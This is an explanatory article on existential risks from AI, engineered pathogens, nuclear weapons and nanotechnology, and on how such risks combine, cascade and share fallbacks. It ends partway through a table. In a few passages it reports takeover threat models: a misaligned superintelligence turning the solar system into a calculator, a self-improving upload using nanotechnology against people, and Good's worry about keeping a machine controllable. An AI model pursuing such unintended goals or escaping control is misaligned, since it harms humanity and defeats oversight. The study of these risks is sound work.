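# Existential Risks from Several Technologies: Does One Failure Remove the Fallbacks for the Others?

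## What does it mean for one technology's failure to remove the fallbacks for the others?

Existential risks are dangers that could kill everyone or leave the survivors unable ever to recover. Some are natural, such as a large asteroid impact, but researchers in the field expect most of the danger in the coming century to come from human activity. Four technologies are prominent in their work: artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and molecular nanotechnology. Any of them could cause a disaster by itself, and that might also change humanity's chances with the others, by setting off a second disaster or destroying what people would need to survive one. A fallback is a way for humanity to survive or recover that is still available after another has failed, such as a stockpile of antidotes or enough preserved knowledge to rebuild industry.

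### Existential and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster or learn to cope with it, however dreadful it is, while a terminal one kills or permanently cripples them. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The bad outcome would annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years would be a global but endurable disaster.

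Ten years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) added duration to the scheme, so that an existential risk had to affect all, or almost all, future generations. It also divided such risks into four classes. Humanity may go extinct. It may survive but stagnate for ever, for example after a collapse without recovery. It may reach the highest level of technology, but in a form that permanently wastes most of what that technology could have achieved. Or it may start well at that level and lose everything later. An existential catastrophe, then, is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects, by extinction, by collapse without recovery or by a lasting bad order. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may still recover.

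Bostrom uses a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows why recovery matters. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the larger difference was between the two wars, though he believed most people would say it was between peace and the first war. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and the second war would prevent all the human history that might have happened in that time. This reasoning assumes that the survivors of the first war rebuild. If they cannot, most of that history is lost after the first war too. Whether a war that kills 99% of people is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on what the survivors have left to rebuild with.

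People living in the aftermath could not be sure whether the catastrophe was existential or only global. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses whether a catastrophe should count as existential because of what eventually happens or because of the prospects beforehand. If the definition requires permanent loss, what eventually happens decides the matter, so a society that escapes against long odds has been through only a global catastrophe, however hopeless its position once looked.

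### The four technologies

Discussions of existential risk from AI focus mainly on superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The central fear is that such a system would be misaligned, meaning it would not pursue what its makers or humanity intend. In an example from Bostrom, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

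Engineered pathogens are viruses or other microbes that people have altered, on purpose or by accident, in ways that make them spread or kill more effectively. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a strain of mousepox with 100% mortality, which also killed half of the vaccinated mice.

Nuclear weapons are the oldest of the four. An all-out war between the United States and Russia might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate. Bostrom left open whether such a war would kill everyone, and warned that civilization could collapse even if some people survived.

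Molecular nanotechnology is a projected method of building objects to atomic precision from a detailed design, simple chemicals and energy. Its most feared product is a robot the size of a bacterium that feeds on organic matter and copies itself until it has eaten the biosphere. Building the robot would not require rare isotopes or a large factory, as building a nuclear weapon does. Bostrom expected the robot to be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against it.

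### Two senses of failure

A technology can fail by doing harm, as when a virus escapes or missiles are launched. It can also fail by not arriving in time when people were relying on it for rescue. Arguments about fallbacks easily confuse these two kinds of failure because the same technologies can cause disasters or prevent them. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), notes that biotechnology might yield a virus as contagious as influenza and as lethal as HIV, but can also yield better diagnostics, vaccines and antiviral drugs. Nanotechnology might produce weapons more destructive than thermonuclear bombs, or stronger protection against disease than any vaccine. Superintelligent machines might leave humanity with no future, or do the scientific and strategic thinking that secures one. Even nuclear weapons might help in a small way, since a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb might divert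 an asteroid.

Preventing one kind of failure can cause the other. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would rule out a takeover by a misaligned system, but it would also guarantee that no superintelligence ever helped against a pandemic or a self-copying robot. Unlike a takeover, the absence of a technology does no damage by itself. It becomes fatal only if some other danger strikes and people have no other way to counter it. Anyone who claims that humanity would be lost without AI therefore has to show that the other danger is real and that the remaining remedies would not be enough.

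The two failures can also happen at once. If people build a superintelligence to deal with their other problems and it turns out to be misaligned, they face a new threat and lose the help they expected from it.

### Four relations between two risks

Two risks are independent when the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. For example, an asteroid heading for Earth doesn't affect whether programmers give a superintelligence the wrong goals. Clear examples of independence are harder to find among the four technologies, because the same governments may be involved with several of them.

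A common cause is one condition that raises several risks at once. The mousepox researchers soon published their work openly, and Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain dangerous findings from open research in biotechnology or nanotechnology. On that view, open publication raises both risks. An engineered plague would not make anyone release a destructive robot, but news of the plague would suggest that dangerous methods were reaching people who would use them, which would be a reason to worry about the robot too.

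One catastrophe can also trigger another or make it more damaging, in a sequence called a cascade. Bostrom describes an upload, a human mind that runs on a computer, which improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds everyone else's and then perfects designs for nanotechnology. If the upload used those designs against people, its takeover would cause the nanotechnological disaster.

In the fourth relation, one risk may remove the means of surviving another without changing its probability. Bostrom's example is the depletion of the most easily exploitable coal, oil and minerals. An industrial society can continue by extracting deposits that are harder to reach. But if a cataclysm destroyed its technology, the survivors would start from worse conditions than their ancestors did and might never industrialize again. Bostrom adds that a good record of past technology would make recovery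 easier, so one fallback can partly replace another even in this case.

Conditional probabilities make the differences exact. Write P(B | A) for the probability of event B given that event A has happened.

- If A and B are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B).
- If they share a cause and have no other link, P(B | A) is higher than P(B), but the excess disappears once one knows whether the cause was present.
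- In a cascade the excess remains even then, because A itself brings B about.
- Where A removes a fallback, P(B | A) may equal P(B) exactly. What rises is the probability that humanity never recovers from B.

Even very good estimates of how likely each catastrophe is can therefore miss the loss of a fallback entirely. The remedies also differ. Acting on a common cause lowers several risks together, whereas stopping a cascade requires a barrier between two particular events. Neither measure helps much against the loss of a fallback, so people would have to keep the fallback itself in working order or have a second one ready. Two of these relations can also hold at once. A nuclear war, for example, might make the release of an engineered virus more likely and also wreck the factories that make vaccines.

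### Where the question came from

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) recounts that scientists' worries about global catastrophe first drew wide attention after the Second World War and were mainly about nuclear weapons. In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They were concerned about the harm that one existing technology could do.

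Ten years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

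The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, says that people who quote the passage almost always leave out the opening sentence and the proviso. On his reading, Good believed that the nuclear arms race, pollution and war had outgrown human problem-solving, and that only better thinking could save humanity. In 1965 Good mainly feared that a superintelligent machine would come too late to help. The proviso shows that he had also considered that the machine might do harm, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) he suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

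When Good received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. In it he recalled writing his sentence about survival during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought people could not stop the machines from taking over because of international competition. Barrat obtained a copy of the biography years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. It is only slight evidence that Good had a worked-out position, because the remarks are a few sentences long, are worded as suspicion, and include little argument. In the passage Barrat reproduces, Good also does not say that the older dangers had gone away. If both his original sentence and the revised one were true, humanity would not survive whether or not it built the machine.

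The computer scientist Bill Joy traced his own alarm to the autumn of that year, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans "an endangered species". Bostrom's 2002 paper added nuclear war and roughly ranked all four technologies, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion. By 2008 the subject had its own substantial collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter (2008) discussed AI as both a positive and a negative factor in global risk and considered which dangerous technology should come first. According to Beard and Torres, part of the field has more recently turned from ethics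 towards the study of global systems.

### Catastrophe, survivors, recovery

The outcome depends on whether a catastrophe happens, whether anyone survives it, and whether humanity ever regains its long-term prospects. Extinction and survival without recovery both count as existential catastrophes. A lasting bad order counts as survival without recovery, even if billions of people live under it. If humanity recovers, it again faces the risk of catastrophe, along with whatever dangerous technologies it has kept or reinvented.

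Bostrom leans towards optimism at the third fork. He thinks one might expect people to rebuild even if global civilization collapsed completely, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people would not recover. The loss of a fallback is one possible explanation.

The questions about the first fork are how separate risks add up, what makes them rise together, and whether AI could set off other catastrophes, although a cascade can also worsen the odds at the later forks. Fallbacks matter at the second and third forks, where the questions are which disasters leave survivors able to recover, what other routes to survival exist, and which failures would close those routes. The order in which technologies arrive matters at all three forks. The case for putting AI risk first also involves all three, since a misaligned superintelligence might leave no survivors, or leave some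 and prevent them from ever recovering.

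## How do several separate risks add up to one total?

Total existential risk is the probability that at least one existential catastrophe happens in a stated period, such as the next hundred years, whatever its cause. Calculating it requires an estimate for each danger and knowledge of how the dangers are connected. The calculation is easiest when the dangers are independent.

### The product formula

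Suppose humanity faces n independent risks, and write pᵢ for the probability that risk i leads to an existential catastrophe within the period. Humanity escapes that risk with probability 1 − pᵢ. It has to escape all of them to keep its long-term prospects, and the probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. The probability of survival, S, is therefore

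S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

and total existential risk is 1 − S. Survival here means escaping every existential catastrophe, not merely staying alive.

Suppose a new safety measure lowers risk i by an amount d. One factor in the product grows from 1 − pᵢ to 1 − pᵢ + d, and the others stay the same. S therefore rises by d times the product of the other factors, which is the probability of surviving all the other risks. That product equals S/(1 − pᵢ), so the gain is S × d/(1 − pᵢ). This is exact for any reduction, up to complete removal of the risk.

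This is because protection against one danger saves humanity only if nothing else destroys it. The table below uses invented numbers, with the pandemic risk fixed at 3% and the AI risk set at 10%, 50% or 90%. The last two columns show how many percentage points the chance of survival would rise if each risk were cut by one point.

| AI risk | Survival | Gain from one point off AI | Gain from one point off pandemics |
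|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 48.5% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9.7% | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The gain from work on AI is the same in every row because it depends only on the chance of surviving pandemics. The gain from work on pandemics falls as AI risk rises. When AI risk is 10%, reducing it by one percentage point is worth about 8% more than reducing pandemic risk by the same amount, which would hardly affect anyone's choice between them. When AI risk is 90%, it is worth nearly ten times as much. The interaction between independent risks is therefore small unless at least one of them is very large.

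Vaccines and quarantine are worth less in the last row because most of the people they would save from a pandemic would lose their future to AI anyway. They still work as well as they do in the first row, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.10 doesn't mean that AI has removed a fallback.

When all the risks are small, adding them up is nearly always accurate enough. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* explains why using two independent events, each with probability p. The chance that at least one happens is 2p − p², so addition overstates the answer by p². If p is 1%, the error is only 0.01 percentage points. But for the chance of getting at least one tails in two coin tosses, addition gives 100%, when the right answer is 75%.

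Many moderate risks can still make a large total. Under the product formula, ten independent risks of 10% each give a total of about 65%, although they sum to 100%. Cutting any one of them by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by only 0.39 points, because people would have to survive the other nine as well. This discount is the same for all ten, however, so it is no reason to work on one rather than another. The ranking depends on how the risks differ, through the term 1 − pᵢ.

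The formula also implies that progress against one risk makes progress against the others more valuable. With two independent risks of 50% each, the chance of survival is 25%. Removing one risk raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 points, and removing the other then raises it to 100%, a gain of 50 points. Someone who judged by the first gain alone could easily underestimate the second.

### Nested, independent and exclusive risks

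The risks may not be independent. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures. An engineered pathogen causes an existential catastrophe in 10 of them, and AI does so in 20 of them (these numbers are invented too). The total risk depends on how many futures contain both catastrophes.

If the risks are nested, all 10 of the pathogen futures are among the 20 AI futures, and the total is 20%. If the risks are independent, humanity escapes both with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the total is 28%. If they are mutually exclusive, no future contains both, and the total is 30%. Partial overlaps can give any total from 20% to 30%. In every case, the total equals the sum of the two probabilities minus the probability that both events happen.

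If people eliminate the pathogen risk and leave the AI risk at 20%, the total risk doesn't change in the nested case, but it falls by 8 points in the independent case and 10 points in the exclusive case. Eliminating the AI risk instead would lower the total by 10, 18 or 20 points. In each case, the reduction equals the probability that the eliminated catastrophe would have happened without the other. Eliminating the pathogen risk can therefore lower the total by the full 10 points or not at all, even though the estimates for the two separate risks are the same in every case.

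This calculation assumes that removing one risk leaves the other unchanged, which is false when one catastrophe causes the other. Suppose the risks are nested because the pathogen disaster causes the AI disaster in 10 of the 20 AI futures. Removing the pathogen risk would then prevent those 10 AI catastrophes as well, and survival would rise by 10 points instead of zero. The two nested cases have identical probabilities, so anyone predicting what an intervention would achieve also needs to know whether one catastrophe causes the other.

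Overlap between risks lowers the total only if the separate estimates stay fixed. A war that made two catastrophes more likely would increase their overlap, but it would also raise both estimates, so the total could easily go up. Whether real risks overlap in this way depends on their causes.

Exclusive risks are rarer, but Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one* discusses a pair that comes close. One is the great filter, a hypothetical obstacle that stops nearly all life in the universe from developing into a civilization that spreads through space. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it will probably stop humans too. The other is an unfriendly artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities that is hostile or indifferent to people. Miller treats the two risks as anti-correlated and builds models in which humanity is in danger from at most one of them.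 A possible reason is that a machine that destroyed its makers might itself spread through space, so such machines would not explain why space looks empty.

Miller concludes that people should possibly be more optimistic if they have convincing evidence for both risks than if they have it for only one. If at most one of the risks is real, the evidence for at least one of them must be misleading, which gives people some reason to distrust the evidence for the other too. The result concerns what people should believe, and two real dangers would still be no safer than one.

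### Moss's model of career choice

Jonas Moss's *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies the product formula to the choice of which risk to work on. A person can spend a career on one risk and lower its probability by a tiny amount d, which varies between risks according to the person's talents. Moss assumes that the person cares only about whether the world survives. A career spent on risk i, which has probability pᵢ, multiplies the probability of survival by 1 + d/(1 − pᵢ), so the best choice is the risk with the highest d/(1 − pᵢ).

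In Moss's example, the risks are 90% for AI, 10% for biology and 1% for asteroids. A person choosing a career is equally good at reducing the biological and asteroid risks, and less good at reducing the risk from AI. The model favours biology over asteroids because each unit of reduction in biological risk counts for about 10% more, since 0.99/0.90 is 1.1. The advantage is much larger for AI. To justify choosing biology over AI, the person would have to reduce the biological risk by more than nine times as much as they could reduce the AI risk. Moss finds that the AI career beats the asteroid career even though the person has less talent for it.

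These results depend heavily on the 90% estimate for AI risk. If AI risk were 10%, the same as biological risk, its advantage over biology would disappear and the person should choose the larger reduction. Moss also notes that the three probabilities add up to more than 100%, which is possible because they describe independent events that can overlap. The world ends if at least one of them happens.

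The model still works when the numbers are uncertain. For example, a career in AI safety might either solve the whole problem or achieve nothing. The person can then use the expected risk and the expected reduction in the same formula, as long as their uncertainty about one danger is independent of their uncertainty about the others. Within a single danger, the size of the risk and the size of the reduction can still depend on each other.

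A commenter asked whether that independence was reasonable, because some uncertainties affect several risks at once, such as whether people could recover after a civilization collapsed. Moss replied that the uncertainties will often be independent, and that uncertainty about doom from AI is probably unrelated to uncertainty about doom from pandemics. But recovery is a good example of a shared uncertainty. Suppose there is an even chance that survivors of a collapse could never rebuild, and that each of two disasters carries a 20% existential risk if they couldn't and none if they could. The average risk from each disaster is 10%, so the product formula gives 81% survival and a gain of 9 points from preventing one of them. The correct figures are 82% and 8 points.

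The error in that example is small. It is more serious in the nested case, where Moss's rule would give the pathogen risk a positive value even though eliminating it gained nothing. Anyone using the rule to choose between careers would therefore need to check how the risks overlap as well as how large they are.

### How people divide money among risks

Unlike Moss's person, who has to choose one risk, a government or foundation can divide its money among several. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best division and then tested whether people could find it. Their model divides a fixed budget among several independent risks. For each risk, s is the probability of surviving it if nobody spends anything, and a, its addressability, is how much that probability would rise if the whole budget were spent on it. Half the budget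 produces half the increase. Even the full budget cannot reduce the probability of any disaster to zero.

The best way to divide the money depends on the ratio s/a, which Elga and colleagues call the complacency of a risk. It is the inverse of Moss's measure, because s equals 1 − p. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. As spending makes that risk more survivable, its ratio rises. Once it reaches the next-lowest ratio, the two risks should share further money equally. This continues until the budget runs out, so some risks may get nothing.

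An invented example shows how this works with $100 million:

| Disaster | Chance of surviving it now | Increase from the full budget | Ratio s/a | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 points | 0.5 | $75 million |
| B | 40% | 40 points | 1 | $25 million |
| C | 80% | 10 points | 8 | nothing |

The first $50 million goes to A, which brings its ratio up to 1. A and B then split the remaining $50 million. Overall survival rises from 3.2% to 10%. An equal three-way split would give 7.4%. Spending everything on B, where each dollar buys the largest direct reduction in risk, would give 6.4%. Spending everything on A would give 9.6%, which is close to the best result.

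In the first experiment, in November 2023, participants imagined that they were the executive director of an organization that works to reduce existential risk. They had to divide a hypothetical $100 million among three projects to minimize the probability that any of three independent disasters would occur. The researchers recruited 1,199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and kept the 783 who finished and passed an attention check. Each participant did six of 120 different tasks. The researchers picked the tasks so that the best answers covered the whole range from nearly equal shares to everything on one project.

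Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured the spread by entropy, which is zero when one project gets everything and about 1.10 when three projects get equal shares. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' allocations averaged 1.03. Part of this gap may come from averaging, because the researchers' description suggests that they used the average allocation for each task. If different people put all their money on different projects, the average looks even although nobody chose an even split.

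Their other main result is that participants gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, although they rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily. The researchers fitted a simple rule to both the participants' allocations and the best allocations. The rule weighs survival probability and addressability (how easily money could reduce a risk) separately. The weight on addressability was 2.39 for participants and 2.98 for the best allocations, while the weight on survival probability was 0.97 for participants and 3.63 for the best allocations. Careless or random answers would have weakened both weights, so they don't easily explain why the shortfall is so much larger for survival probability.

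The participants also did not put all their money on the most addressable risk, as they should have if they had misunderstood the aim and tried to maximize the sum of the survival probabilities instead of their product. The simple rule matched their average answers better (a correlation of 0.84) than the best allocations did (0.74). The researchers had fitted the rule's two weights to those answers, which gave it some advantage, but it still matched better after a correction for this.

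A second experiment, in January 2024, tested whether a clearer presentation would help. One group of 797 people saw the same tasks described as chances of avoiding a disaster instead of chances of suffering it. A second group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival probability. In the example above, those factors would be 3 for A, 2 for B and 1.125 for C, so participants could have ranked the projects without any calculation. About 59% of the people who started in the second group failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other group and in the first experiment.

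Neither presentation improved the allocations. The answers correlated strongly with those from the first experiment, at 0.83 and 0.90. The researchers also report a test that found no difference at all between the average allocations, but it could hardly have found one, because the three shares in every task add up to the whole budget regardless of the wording. A further analysis that allowed for this constraint also found no significant effect. The new wording may even have made the allocations worse, since their correlation with the best allocations fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both groups, and the fitted weight on survival probability fell to 0.34 and 0.40.

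Elga and colleagues recommend that advisers show decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total existential risk, instead of listing separate projects with their risk reduction per dollar. This seems sensible, since people would no longer have to do the multiplication themselves, but the experiments did not test it. The participants were members of the public, not policymakers. The tasks also assumed that the last dollar spent on a risk achieves as much as the first, which the researchers acknowledge is usually unrealistic.

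*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports a related experiment, a game of up to 100 rounds. In each round, participants had a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of going "extinct", which ended the game and cost them their accumulated bonus. They could pay a small fixed amount to halve the risk in that round, and pay again to halve it again. They spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. Larger risks justified more spending in this game even without any subtle interaction, because halving a 10% risk removes 5 percentage points, while halving a 2.5% risk removes 1.25 for the same price. Participants still erred in the same direction as in the allocation tasks.

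### Does the effect matter at realistic levels of risk?

The allocation tasks often contained enormous risks. In an online discussion of the study, Vasco Grilo pointed out that the disasters in its main example had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, leaving less than a 0.1% chance of survival. He thought humanity's near-term chance of avoiding extinction was close to 100%. If so, one can add up the reductions in the separate risks and, ignoring diminishing returns, spend everything on the risk that a dollar reduces most. Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are very close to zero.

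Grilo replied that they don't have to be that close, and that risks of 10% are small enough. He wrote out the product for two risks. The gain in the probability of survival is the sum of each risk's reduction times the probability of surviving the other risk, plus a term that is negligible when the reductions are small. If both risks are at most 10%, the multipliers are at least 0.9, so the gain is roughly the sum of the two reductions. For example, cutting two 10% risks by one percentage point each raises the probability of survival by 1.81 points, while adding the reductions gives 2.

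Elga compared the value of making the same small improvement to humanity's chance of surviving either of two risks. If that chance is 90% for one risk and 99% for the other, the improvement is worth 10% more when applied to the more dangerous one. If the chances are 80% and 99%, it's worth about 24% more. Elga accepted that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%, and Grilo was satisfied with this.

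They therefore agreed about the mathematics, but the size of the risks remains open. Grilo's estimate also covered only human extinction, which is one part of existential risk. If someone thinks every existential risk is below 10%, a correction of a tenth is probably much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. But the correction is nearly tenfold for someone who puts the risk from AI at 90%, and it could decide where the money goes.

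Elga noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had made the point about very small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020). Elga also cited the appendix for the less intuitive fact behind the study, that the best use of resources depends on how likely humanity already is to survive each risk. In one of the study's examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because it brings the chance of surviving both to 3.6% instead of 3.2%.

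In the main text of the book, Ord measures the importance of an existential risk by its contribution to the total. He proposes that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources in proportion to those contributions. *A critique of The Precipice*, written for a competition to find weaknesses in influential texts, praises his treatment of how risks combine but objects that he doesn't justify this principle. The critics traced it to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, where they found it only as a conjecture. They also doubt that the risks are equally tractable, since scientists understand dangerous pathogens much better than they understand how an AI system might go wrong.

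The principle follows from a fairly natural assumption about diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of it. The next dollar then reduces the risk by an amount proportional to the size of the risk divided by the money already spent on it. For small risks, a planner should move money until this amount is equal for all of them, which happens when spending is proportional to risk. For large risks, the product formula adds the factor 1/(1 − p), so spending should be roughly proportional to p/(1 − p), as long as the money removes only a small part of each risk. With AI at 10% and pandemics at 3%, that means spending 3.6 times as much on AI as on pandemics, compared with 3.3 times if spending were proportional to p. With AI at 90%, it means spending about 290 times as much, compared with 30. If returns don't diminish at all, as in the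 experiments, the principle fails, and the best plan for small risks is to spend everything on one of them.

The quantity p/(1 − p) also determines how much people would gain by eliminating a risk. The critics give an example in which the risk of extinction is 1 in 6 from AI and 1 in 100,000 from asteroids. They conclude that eliminating the AI risk would be at least 17,000 times as valuable as eliminating the asteroid risk, which is roughly the ratio of the two probabilities. If the risks are independent, the product formula gives a ratio of about 20,000.

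Even a perfectly calculated total would be an incomplete measure. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, gives two reasons, both drawn from Ord. First, existential catastrophes may not all be equally bad. A permanent collapse might be somewhat better or worse than extinction, although either would be far worse than a future in which humanity achieved its full potential. Second, and more relevant to AI, some risks are more likely to occur in worlds where humanity's potential is high, and a technology that raises existential risk may also bring humanity closer to achieving that potential. The total would include the danger from such a technology but not the benefit.

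## What makes existential risks rise together or follow one another?

The product formula gives the right total only for independent risks, and the human-made risks share causes and fallbacks. The governments that own nuclear weapons also regulate the laboratories, so a dispute between them could make several catastrophes more likely at once. People would depend on the same farms and hospitals after any disaster, so losing the farms could make an otherwise survivable catastrophe permanent.

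### Risk factors and great-power war

Toby Ord borrowed a method from public health to study such connections. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease sort ill health by its causes, such as cancer and heart attacks. They also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked, since smoking contributes to many diseases without being one. Similarly, a risk factor is a condition that raises existential risk without being an existential catastrophe. Its size is how much total existential risk would fall if the condition went away.

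Ord's main example is war between great powers. He thinks ruling out such a war this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total at about one in six, so a cut of a tenth would lower it from 16.7% to 15%. He reckons this difference could be as large as the risk from all natural causes combined. These estimates are his own judgements, because there is no record of existential catastrophes to calculate them from.

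The same estimate is consistent with very different views of how likely and how dangerous a great-power war is. If the chance of such a war this century is 20% (an invented figure), total existential risk must be about 23% with a war and 15% without one. If the chance is 50%, the risk with a war is only about 18%. A risk factor can therefore matter because it is very dangerous or because it is very likely, and the reduction in total risk isn't enough to tell which.

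Adding Ord's 1.7 points for war to separate estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons would also be a mistake, because some catastrophes would be counted twice. If a losing army released an engineered virus, the catastrophe would count under both war and pathogens, since removing either would have prevented it. Public health has the same overlap, because a death from lung cancer can also count as a death from smoking.

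Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice revisited*, an update to his book, that the risk of nuclear war had increased because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. War is a common cause only if it raises other risks too, and it plausibly would, because governments at war have reasons to hurry the development of new weapons and to stop telling their enemies about outbreaks of disease.

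Factors other than war could also link these risks. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, a page by ALLFED, an organization that works on feeding people after global disasters, gives climate change as an example. Drought and heat kill people directly and also increase the number of refugees seeking safety in countries with more food. ALLFED also counts rapid progress in AI as a risk factor because it could heighten nuclear tensions and make biological weapons easier to build.

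### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A weakness in global governance could expose people to risks from many technologies, including some not yet invented. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

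Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his hypothetical, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Even if most people never wanted to use such a bomb, a few would. Physicists could try to keep the method secret, but others would rediscover it. Governments could confiscate batteries and glass, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

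His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
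- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems of coordination, especially when they think their national security is at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than the one for an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity always recovered.

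The first feature would leave people exposed to a cheap bomb and to a virus that anyone could make at home. The second would leave them exposed to a weapon that rewards whichever country strikes first, or to a profitable industrial process that harms everyone. Separate estimates of these dangers all rely on the same guess about how well people will police and govern themselves. If that guess is too hopeful, all the estimates will be too low.

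Measures aimed at one technology leave the shared weakness in place. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesize DNA for everyone else, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. That would make it harder to build a virus, but it would not stop someone from building a bomb that was easy to make. A general remedy would require far more preventive policing and much stronger global governance, and for some inventions it would have to include real-time surveillance of everyone. A world government with those powers might become a lasting tyranny, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Heavy surveillance might also radicalize people and add to the few who want to destroy civilization.

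Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what remains in the urn. Bostrom regards that as an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The history of nuclear weapons is consistent with either view. No country has used an atomic bomb in war since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and only nine states had any when Bostrom wrote. He gives some credit to treaties, which suggests that people can manage a dangerous technology without a world government. But the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium helped the treaties work, and the next dangerous technology may not need a scarce ingredient.

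### Defences that fail together

People may rely on the same defences against two unrelated dangers. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide these defences into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. Humanity is resilient partly because people live scattered over the planet and some have several years of stored food. An engineered virus could cause extinction only if someone released it, doctors and governments failed to contain it, and it eventually reached even the most isolated communities or left too few people to recover.

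The probability of extinction is therefore a product:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(global scale, given a catastrophe) × P(extinction, given global scale)

Halving any of the factors halves the result, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend usually spending significant amounts on all three layers. Someone who also cares about the deaths in smaller disasters has a reason to favour prevention, because people need it more often than they need the later layers.

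The formula is exact only if each probability is calculated given the failures before it. Suppose prevention, response and resilience each fail one time in ten under normal conditions. Multiplying gives a 0.1% chance of extinction. But if the catastrophes that get past prevention mostly happen in wartime, hospitals may already be full and food stores low. If the response then has a 50% chance of failing and resilience a 30% chance, the chance of extinction is 1.5%, fifteen times as high.

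Engineers who design backup systems use a simple model, the beta-factor model, to estimate how often components fail together. It divides each component's failures into those that happen separately and those with a cause that disables all the components at once, such as a power cut that stops both of a plant's cooling pumps. β (beta) is the fraction of a component's failures that have such a shared cause.

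If two layers each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If a fifth of each layer's failures instead come from a shared cause (β = 0.2), that cause disables both layers with probability 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. Each layer also has an 8% chance of failing on its own, and both do so with probability 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, which brings the total to about 2.64%. The next table gives the results for other values of β, and for a third layer that the same cause would also disable.

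| Shared fraction of failures (β) | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
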